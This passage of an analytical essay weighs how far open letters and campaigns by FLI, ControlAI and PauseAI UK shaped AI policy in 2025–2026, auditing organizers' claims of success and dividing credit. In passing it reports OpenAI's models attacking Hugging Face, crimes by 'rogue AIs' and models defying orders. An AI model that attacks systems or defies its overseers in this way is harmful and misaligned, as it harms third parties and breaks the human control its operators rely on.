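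That sentence is hard to code. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* noted that Trump seemed unaware that "superintelligence" has a specific meaning. In the same speech, he ordered government documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" sounds fake. He also refused to "stifle growth", so a coder can record that he opposes slowing AI down, but not that he wants machines that surpass humans at everything. Tracking the window by searching official documents for "superintelligence" will show a large jump after that date that has nothing to do with any petition.

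### After letters or after incidents?

With a full set of dated positions, the evaluator could check whether changes cluster after letters. If four letters came out in a year, the 30-day windows after them would cover about a third of the days. If 40 politicians or companies changed position that year, about 13 would do so in those windows by chance, so finding 15 there would not be evidence that the letters had an effect. The evaluator could use the same method to check whether changes cluster after incidents.

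This method fails when the windows overlap, as they did in the summer of 2026. Of the 30 days that began with Pacing the Frontier on 28 July, 23 also fall within 30 days of OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked Hugging Face. For that period, the evaluator has to rely on the reasons people gave and on what they had already said.

Pacing the Frontier can't have caused Anthropic's support for "Prepare", because the company called for a way to pause almost eight weeks before the letter. That call also came before the Hugging Face attack, the summer's best-known incident, so the attack didn't cause it either. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. The letter is more likely to have influenced OpenAI, which set out its position when it endorsed the letter. But OpenAI had already floated agreed limits on the pace of development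 in 2023, so the letter may only have prompted it to return to an old idea.

The case for a letter's influence on the Sanders and Casar bill depends partly on when the sponsors introduced it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives 3 September, which would put the bill before Jacob Coxon's resignation. The correct date is almost certainly 23 September, because in the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar responds to a remark Trump made on the 22nd about encouraging superintelligence. But the sponsors probably had a plan earlier, since Data for Progress published its poll on their proposal on 9 September. Coxon may have made the bill more newsworthy without being the reason for it.

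Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its press release also says that AI can now create new viruses and automate AI research, and doesn't mention any open letter. FLI's statement could still have supplied the idea, since its signers had demanded a ban on superintelligence 11 months earlier. But FLI's prohibition would end once there was scientific consensus and public support, while the bill's ban is permanent. If the sponsors started from FLI's statement, they dropped its central condition. Staff drafts would show whether they used the statement.

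Two commentators have attributed their changes of mind to events. thezvi wrote that before the Hugging Face attack he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down at that point, and that afterwards he thought OpenAI might need to stop and fix its problems. The writer Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026), had grown skeptical of AI's abilities after GPT-4. By September he wanted voters and their representatives to take control from the companies, and he attributed the change to the summer's mathematical results and the crimes committed by rogue AIs. Neither man holds office, and people are not always right about why they changed their minds.

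Some changes followed warnings from insiders rather than letters or incidents. Common Dreams reported that Ansari called for a pause and a ban after Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that superintelligence was arriving. Evaluators should therefore record insider warnings as a separate category.

On this evidence, incidents and new capabilities explain the timing of the 2026 changes better than the letters do. The letters' most plausible contribution was a ready-made demand that politicians could use when they wanted one. This is harder to rule out than an effect on timing, because a well-known demand can go unused for a year and then appear in a bill whose sponsors never mention where they first saw it.

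### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Campaigners sometimes argue that demanding a ban will make required testing look moderate by comparison, even if nobody adopts the ban. Social scientists call a related idea the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested it in two online experiments.

In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers randomly varied the first group's demand and tactics. It demanded either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals, and it used either peaceful marches or actions such as blocking traffic and dousing streets with animal blood. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,656 people and two climate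 groups. The radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, instead of phasing fossil fuels out of cars and buildings over 15 years.

Radical tactics by one group increased support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 on a 100-point scale when the other group damaged property and threw stones, and 69.3 when it marched peacefully. In the animal rights experiment, the corresponding averages were 5.25 and 5.01 on a seven-point scale. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

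Radical demands had almost no effect on support for the moderate group. Averaging the published results across both kinds of tactics gives it support of 71.5 in the climate experiment when the other group made the radical demand, and 71.0 when the other group made the moderate one. Participants also rated the moderate group's agenda as about equally radical in both cases, and that rating is the closest the study comes to measuring the Overton window. In the first experiment, participants identified somewhat more with the moderate group after reading a radical demand, but this did not replicate.

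The result counts against the argument about bans, because an open letter calling for a ban combines a radical demand with one of the mildest tactics. The group making the demand also loses support. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its demand was radical.

The experiments don't rule out a small benefit. The half-point difference in the climate experiment has a margin of error of nearly three points. The researchers also measured support for groups rather than policies, and they tested members of the public rather than lawmakers choosing among bills. On the other hand, they acknowledge that showing people the two groups one after the other probably favored finding a benefit. A ban on superintelligence may not seem radical to the public, since 64% supported something close to it in FLI's poll, and in that case there is little contrast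 with more moderate proposals.

### Perceived norms and common knowledge

FLI's stated goal for its 2025 statement was to create common knowledge, which doesn't require anyone to change their opinion. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, showed that people's own opinions and their beliefs about others' opinions can change separately.

Researchers first ran an experiment with more than 1,600 participants before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read that a ruling in favor was likely, and others that it was unlikely. Those who read that it was likely thought Americans were more supportive of gay marriage, and were also more supportive themselves.

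The researchers then surveyed 1,063 people five times between March and late July, before and after the real ruling. This time people's estimates of other Americans' support rose, but their own attitudes did not change. The second study had no control group, because the whole country heard about the ruling, but it is closer to what happens when a campaign makes news.

The size of the rise is unclear. In *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, published in Behavioral Scientist, members of the research team wrote that it was twice the increase in personal support over the previous 15 years. Polls show that personal support grew by roughly 20 points in that time, which would make the rise about 40 points. That is hard to believe, and the researchers may have meant twice the average yearly increase.

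A later study suggests that people were responding less to the court than to the public reaction. For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed Americans around the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. After the ruling, people's estimates of how many Americans supported legal abortion rose by 2.4 points among those surveyed repeatedly and 2.0 points in separate samples, while personal opinions changed little. The researchers argue that heavy coverage of opposition to the ruling led people to see more support for abortion rights.

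A letter has much less authority than the Supreme Court, but the abortion study suggests that authority may not be what matters. If readers judge public opinion by the reaction they see, a launch that draws mostly ridicule could convince them that few people want a ban. Coverage of a letter with signers from both parties might convince them that many do.

Employees' letters may have an advantage here, because colleagues can recognize the signers' names. A rough count that thezvi quoted found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab. An Anthropic employee with private worries learned that more than 500 colleagues were willing to express concern publicly, while a Google employee might have concluded that few colleagues were.

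Organizers can test this effect with fewer respondents than they would need to test a change in opinion. They could ask people before and after launch, "What percentage of Americans do you think support a ban on superintelligence?" If the guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), detecting an average change of 2.4 points takes about 1,090 respondents per poll. Detecting the same change in the share who support a ban themselves would take about 6,800. The first poll would also show whether people misjudge public support. If 64% support a ban and people guess 40%, a letter has plenty of room to change their estimate, but it has almost none if they already guess 64%.

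Measuring common knowledge requires one more question, about what people think others would guess. A lawmaker may know that most voters want a ban and still keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues don't know it and will call her an extremist. An evaluator could ask congressional staff both questions, but probably only a few hundred would answer, so the survey could detect only a large change.

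## Checking organizers' success claims

Organizers know things about a campaign that outsiders can't find out, such as which aide answered an email, but they also have the most to gain from making it look good. An evaluator without time for a full study can still check their claims against public records, often within a day or two.

### A five-step audit

1. Restate the claim as a causal sentence: "Without the campaign, this would not have happened", or would have happened later or in a weaker form. Some claims turn out to contain no cause, only two events in order.
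2. Classify what the claim describes as an output, an outcome or an effect.
3. Find the primary record, such as a committee transcript, the exact text that people signed or a register of lobbying contacts. Summaries tend to use stronger verbs than the records do.
4. Look for earlier causes, including the organizers' own earlier work.
5. Check whether other groups claim the same result, or could.

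A claim about an output needs only the first three steps, since nobody else sent the campaign's messages. Before publishing a verdict, the evaluator should show it to the organizers and ask for dated evidence, because proof of an unconfirmed claim may be in private emails.

### FLI's accounts of the pause letter

In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute claimed that its letter from six months earlier had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It added that since then the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had convened emergency meetings, and polls had shown widespread concern.

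The first claim implies that there would have been no global conversation about AI risk without the letter. That is wrong, because ChatGPT was almost four months old when the letter came out, and two congressional committees had already held hearings on AI. The other items make no causal claim, because "since then" only gives the order of events. But a reader who has just been told that the letter started the conversation will probably assume it caused those events too.

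A simple way to check such a list is to compile another for the six months before the letter, using the same standard. It would include the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the EU governments' agreed position on the AI Act and the two hearings of March 2023. Governments were already working on AI policy, so the evaluator would have to show that they did more after the letter than they would have done anyway.

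FLI's lobbying before the letter may also have contributed to the EU item. In *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, FLI's director of policy, Mark Brakel, told Hurst that ever since the Commission proposed the act, FLI had argued that the act should cover systems like GPT, which at the time meant GPT-3. If lawmakers strengthened the draft as FLI wanted, its two years of lobbying may deserve more of the credit than the letter.

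Hurst's article also claims that the letter prompted a formal reply from the European Parliament. This claim holds up better, because there would have been no reply without the letter, though the reply is a small effect. An evaluator would still check who signed the reply, because a few members can answer a letter without Parliament taking a position.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made more modest claims after a year. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, acknowledged that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up. The introduction to his article credits the letter with sparking a debate on whether to halt giant AI experiments temporarily. This claim is much easier to defend than the one about AI risk in general, because the letter itself proposed a pause. FLI's newsletter issue from the same month, *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024), claimed only that the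 letter had helped propel discussions of AI risk forward, which is a contribution claim.

Both anniversary texts from 2024 turned from the pause, which had not happened, to other developments. Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the British summit and the EU's AI Act, while the newsletter celebrated an "unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". The claim about momentum has the same weakness as the one about the Overton window, since FLI did not say what the year would have looked like without the letter. To its credit, FLI's six-month review included a dissent from Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. He said there had been a lot of talk but "not enough action", and that no new laws had passed.

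### Did the organizers expect a pause?

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He gave The Guardian (2023) a similar account and called the letter a success, pointing to the Senate hearings and the British summit. Judging by the records of both events, the letter probably affected some of the senators' questions, but there is little evidence that it led to the summit.

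Tegmark gave these interviews after the letter had failed to bring about a pause, when it was convenient to describe its goal as more modest. But other signers had already expressed doubt that a pause would happen. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signer, said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to put his view on record, according to Fortune (2023). Struckman and Kupiec had also found that the early signers they interviewed had little hope of a pause. So Tegmark is probably telling the truth about what he expected.

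The stated aims differ. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who signed the letter, said in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) six-month review that he had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. Aguirre said in the same review that the letter was more than a warning because it proposed policies. A letter can have several aims, but an evaluator who picks one afterwards can make it look like a success or a failure. It would be fairer to ask FLI for a plan, a funding application or an email to early signers from before 22 March 2023, and to judge the letter by the aims stated there.

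If the pause letter was meant to make AI risk a respectable subject, the best people to ask whether it worked are those who signed CAIS's extinction statement two months later. Some may have signed only because the pause letter came first, while others may have preferred a statement that did not call for a pause and would have signed it anyway.

Tegmark also told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter", and cited a new poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. A single poll can't show a change, so checking this claim requires an earlier poll with the same question.

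### ControlAI's impact report

ControlAI, a group that asks lawmakers themselves to sign, reported on its work from December 2024 to January 2026 (ControlAI, 2026). It said that more than 110 UK lawmakers were supportive, that about half of those it had briefed had signed on, and that constituents had sent more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers in the US and UK. It also claimed that its work had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The group had fewer than 15 staff.

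The messages are an output. Just over 30,000 people sent them, or about five each. An outside assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, estimates that emails from ControlAI's UK subscribers had won five to ten signatures from parliamentarians by May 2026. The subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, or at least 1,000 per signature. Although the messages are numerous, emailing seems to have won the fewest British signatures of any method. There is no comparable estimate for the US.

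The 110 lawmakers' support is an outcome, but its significance depends on what they signed. In the statement, they note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and they warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They ask the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful systems. They do not ask for a ban on superintelligence, which is ControlAI's own goal. Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy.

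The campaign claims that about half of the lawmakers it briefs go on to sign. lgonza and a co-author put this conversion rate at 48.5%, excluding politicians who already supported the campaign or who signed without a meeting. Those exclusions make the count careful, but it still doesn't measure how many signed because of the briefing. Lawmakers who agree to meet a group that warns of extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation.

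According to the assessment, there were 125 signers and more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. If each meeting was with a different undecided lawmaker and 48.5% of them signed, the meetings would account for about 78 signers. The other 47 or so would have signed by email or before their meeting. ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by inviting a random half of the lawmakers it has not yet contacted. A few months later, it could compare the number of signers in the two halves, keeping lawmakers who declined to meet in the invited half.

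Sources describe ControlAI's role in the two Lords debates differently. ControlAI's forum post used "led to", and its *2025 Impact report* used "sparked". The outside assessment used "spearheaded" in its summary but later wrote only that the debates "have followed". The primary record is Hansard, the official report of Parliament, which names the member who opened each debate. If that member signed ControlAI's statement before asking for the debate, the claim of influence is plausible, and the member could say whether ControlAI suggested the debate.

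### The Canadian hearings

The Canadian claim is easier to check because the committee's transcripts are public. Luc Thériault, an MP for the Bloc Québécois, which runs only in Quebec, proposed on 17 September 2025 that the House of Commons ethics committee study AI (House of Commons of Canada, *Témoignages*, 2025, in French). The committee agreed to the motion the same day, after members added topics of their own, such as biased algorithms and online prices that change with the buyer's personal data.

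Thériault explained his reasons before the vote, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #3 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He quoted CAIS's one-sentence statement of May 2023 in full and argued that a warning from the people building superintelligence deserved study. He did not mention ControlAI.

On 26 November, he told the committee about the "Statement on Superintelligence", saying "It blew me away", according to House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025). That is the title of FLI's statement, so FLI could quote him in good faith as proof that its campaign had led to the study. But FLI launched the statement on 22 October, five weeks after his motion, and the wording he went on to describe, with pandemics and nuclear war, was CAIS's. He had apparently remembered the two texts as one, which only the earlier transcript shows.

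This is some of the best evidence that any of these statements contributed to an official act, because the politician responsible gave CAIS's sentence as a reason, on the record and before the vote. He quoted it more than two years after CAIS published it, so an evaluator who had stopped looking after a year would have missed it.

CAIS still can't claim to have caused the study, because several other things could have prompted it. In November, Thériault quoted at length from a June article in La Presse in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio described models that defied orders. He also remarked that Canada had appointed a minister for AI. Other committees took up AI within weeks. The Commons industry committee adopted its own study on 22 September (House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026)), and two Senate committees received permission for theirs in October (Senate of Canada's *Committee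 Authorized to Study Matters Related to the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025); Senate of Canada's *Committee Authorized to Study Opportunities and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The ethics committee might well have studied AI that autumn without Thériault, though perhaps with less attention to extinction.

ControlAI could have influenced Thériault in private. On 1 June 2026, a page on its site counted its Canadian briefings over "just over 9 months", which suggests the work began around the end of August 2025, about three weeks before the motion. Canada's official lobbying register, lobbycanada.gc.ca, lists ControlAI's contacts with office holders. *Samuel Buteau*, a page on an unofficial site that republishes such records, counts 114 communications by the group's Canadian lead in the year to July 2026. An evaluator should search the register for any with Thériault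 before 17 September 2025. Finding none would weaken the claim of private influence without refuting it, since the register doesn't cover every email or conversation.

The claim that ControlAI influenced who testified is more plausible. *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (openparliament.ca) lists its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, as a witness. In December the committee had heard from Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture, who told members he had also helped found ControlAI (House of Commons of Canada). Committee members propose witnesses, so they could say who suggested these two.

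Other groups could also claim credit for the hearings. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, testified on 26 November, and openparliament.ca lists FLI's Aguirre and Tegmark as witnesses at the meeting after Miotti's. ControlAI names most of these people in its own post but still credits the hearings to its own work. The Bloc Québécois MPs have since endorsed the Canadian statement in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which shows that ControlAI won over the mover's party at some point, but not necessarily before the motion.

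### ControlAI against other British campaigns

Conversion rates and signature totals are hard to judge without a comparison. The assessment by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI's recruitment of UK parliamentarians with eight other British campaigns on the number of politicians who signed, the time taken, the number of staff and the advantages each campaign started with.

Four of the eight campaigns concerned climate change: Zero Hour, the Net Zero Scrutiny Group (which opposed climate targets), Greenpeace's Climate Vote and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. The others were the Conservative Environment Network, the People's Pledge for a referendum on EU membership, the anti-poverty charity Results UK and a pledge for local councillors run by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. The assessment concluded that ControlAI's recruitment speed was at or near the top of the group, and that it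 had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. It also called further funding for ControlAI one of the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction from AI seriously.

The assessment's figures support a more mixed verdict. This table covers the campaigns that asked members of Parliament to back a specific demand, except the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, which had only about 50 signers in three years. The rates come from dividing totals in the assessment.

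| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Months | Signers per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | about 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

ControlAI's 125 signers include 32 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and almost half of the other 93 sit in the House of Lords. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited at the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The claim that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, while the Palestine campaign reached 6.8% of councillors, also seems to count the 32 devolved members. The 8.9% implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses alone. Without the devolved members, the share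 would be 6.6%.

There are good reasons to rank ControlAI higher than these rates suggest. Signing the Big Ask's motion committed an MP to very little. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, and 61% of the public supported a referendum before the campaign began. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and a subject few MPs had considered. The assessment counts the subject's novelty only as a handicap, but it can also help, since MPs have no party line to defy and no organized opponents in their constituencies.

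The paper discloses a conflict of interest. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. ControlAI also supplied much of the data about itself. The authors chose the eight campaigns for variety rather than by a fixed rule, and all eight were fairly successful. This makes the test harder for ControlAI, but the comparison can't show how often campaigns like it fail.

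The most important limit is that recruitment speed doesn't measure the campaign's effect. AI was becoming more prominent every month between 2024 and 2026, and none of the eight comparisons shows how many lawmakers would have spoken up about it without ControlAI. Another group working on the same issue in the same country and year, such as PauseAI UK, would have been a better comparison for this purpose.

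ControlAI's best-documented result came after its report. In March 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. According to the assessment, Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. Dated drafts with comments could prove that contribution, whatever happened to the amendment.

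### PauseAI UK's first year

PauseAI UK made smaller claims in its review of its first year. It counted 63 politicians who had signed its open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. It also wrote that it had "proposed and helped to organise" the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. An evaluator could compare the drafts with Hansard. Whole sentences appearing in both would be nearly conclusive evidence that PauseAI UK contributed to what MPs said, but not that it changed what the government did.

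The claim about Google shows how an automatic summary can introduce an attribution that no one made. TIME's article on PauseAI UK's letter established that the UK's AI Security Institute did not get access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. PauseAI UK's review noted that the institute did get early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter, but it did not credit the letter for this. The automatic summary below the post, however, described the author as attributing the access at least partly to the letter.

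The institute's own requests could explain the change. Google may also have wanted to avoid a second embarrassing story, in which case the letter would deserve some of the credit, because TIME's article was about the letter. Two models are too few to show a pattern. The institute's staff would know when Google agreed to provide access. If Google agreed before the letter came out, the letter did not cause the change.

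PauseAI UK also organized a march of about 300 people in London and reported that attendance at its protests had doubled roughly every seven months. Unusually, the group expects an outside cause, progress in AI, to be the main driver of its growth, and it describes the AI companies as its most effective marketing tool. That is probably right, so the doubling isn't evidence that the group's methods work.

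### Why organizers report this way

Groups often use reports of this kind to raise money. PauseAI UK needed about £100,000 a year and had funding only until the end of June 2026. ControlAI ended its post with an invitation to donors and was confident that more resources would "translate directly" into more countries where lawmakers act. Both groups therefore had reason to leave out their failures, though that doesn't make their numbers false.

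Reporting success can also be part of the campaign. When a reader praised the post, ControlAI replied that its approach was largely about building common knowledge of the risk, and that things could compound faster as it reached more people. On this theory, telling an MP that 110 colleagues have signed helps win the next signature. FLI's six-month review was also written partly for governments, since it came out weeks before the British summit and included recommendations for it. An evaluator who treats such texts as impartial assessments is using them for a purpose they were not written for.

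Organizers also have a reason to claim less than they could prove. A lawmaker may not want voters to know that a campaign group wrote her speech, so a group that publicly documents its influence may lose access to her. The evaluator can offer to review such evidence confidentially.

### Dividing credit

Several groups can legitimately claim credit for the same result, as in Canada. Suppose the Senate will hold a hearing only if a new AI model makes the subject urgent and at least one open letter suggests what senators should ask about. A company launches the model, two groups each publish a letter, and the Senate holds the hearing.

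Once the model was out, either letter A or letter B would have been enough to bring about the hearing. Removing just one letter would have changed nothing, so each has an effect of zero, even though there would have been no hearing if neither had been sent. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. If each group instead claims full credit for the hearing, a donor who adds up their reports will count it twice.

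In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the participants. To apply it to a hearing, the evaluator lists every order in which the participants could have arrived. Each participant's share of the credit is the fraction of those orders in which their arrival completes the conditions for the hearing.

| Order of arrival | Who completes the conditions |
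|---|---|
| Launch, letter A, letter B | Letter A |
| Launch, letter B, letter A | Letter B |
| Letter A, launch, letter B | Launch |
| Letter B, launch, letter A | Launch |
| Letter A, letter B, launch | Launch |
| Letter B, letter A, launch | Launch |

The launch completes the conditions in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, and each letter's share is 1/6. The shares always add up to the whole result, so no credit is counted twice. Two letters that play the same role get the same credit.

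Shares such as 1/6 are more useful for dividing a fixed amount of credit among several groups after the event than for helping a donor decide whether to fund letter A. Letter A adds nothing if letter B is certain to appear, and a whole hearing if nobody else will write one. A share of 1/6 also does not mean that the letter had a one-in-six chance of causing the hearing, or that the hearing would have been a sixth shorter without it.

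These shares of credit also depend on which contributors are counted. Adding a third letter that could have done the same job raises the launch's share from 2/3 to 3/4 and cuts each letter's from 1/6 to 1/12, so a group can lose half its credit because an unrelated group published a letter. If a donor leaves out the launch because AI companies aren't applying for the grant, the two original letters each get credit for half a hearing.

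The hardest part is knowing what would have happened in combinations that never occurred. The example assumes that a launch without a letter brings no hearing, but the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 would probably have been enough to bring about the May 2023 hearing. If so, the pause letter's share of the credit for the hearing itself is zero.

Probabilities can replace the yes-or-no assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a hearing is zero without a launch, 60% after a launch alone, 80% after a launch and one letter, and 90% after a launch and both letters. Each letter's Shapley share is then about 6.7 percentage points and the launch's is 76.7. But given the launch and the other letter, each letter raised the chance from 80% to 90%, or 10 points. The Shapley share therefore understates a letter's effect here, whereas it overstated it in the first example. Nobody knows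 even roughly what these probabilities would be for the Canadian study, so calculating shares for CAIS, ControlAI and the others would only make guesses look precise.

### Contribution instead of proof

Some evaluators think it is a mistake to demand a counterfactual for advocacy. John Mayne, who worked for Canada's auditor general, proposed an alternative in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001). The evaluator writes down how the program should lead to the result, gathers evidence for each step, considers what else could explain the result, and drafts a "contribution story". They then look for its weakest points and collect more evidence on those. If the steps took place as expected and other influences don't account for the result, the evaluator can reasonably conclude that the program contributed, but not how much.

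*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, argues that most advocacy fails and that success depends heavily on events and on opponents, who adapt to tactics that worked before. The result of a single campaign is therefore not a reliable sign of how good the campaign was. The paper recommends judging organizations over many years instead, by how well they adapt and how much influence informed people in the field think they have. Judging FLI by its pause letter alone would miss the group's two years of work on the EU's AI law, and might credit the letter with the results of that work.

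The objection to softer standards is that almost every claim can meet them. There was a plausible theory of how the pause letter could have an effect, journalists covered it, hearings followed, and FLI could agree that ChatGPT mattered too. The same would be true of nearly any well-publicized AI petition from that spring, including one that changed nothing.

A fair test of the standard is whether it can reject a claim known to be false, such as the claim that FLI's superintelligence statement contributed to the Canadian study. The theory is plausible, the MP who proposed the study named the statement, and FLI's leaders testified, so a careless evaluator using contribution analysis would accept the claim. Checking when Thériault could first have read the statement would show that it came too late to have contributed. Mayne's method can therefore be strict, but only if the evaluator writes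 down in advance which missing step would lead them to reject the claim. Evaluators should also publish how many claims they rejected, because a reader learns little from an evaluator's approval if 19 out of 20 claims receive it.

The AI safety field is small, and the people who know an organization best have often founded, funded or worked with it, as the outside assessment of ControlAI illustrates. Their opinion is worth having, but an evaluator should also ask officials and opponents who dealt with the group, and check some of its claims against the records. A group's willingness to report what didn't work is also useful evidence. The estimate that more than 10,000 emails won only five to ten signatures is better evidence of ControlAI's good judgment than the total of 160,000 messages, provided the group acts on it.
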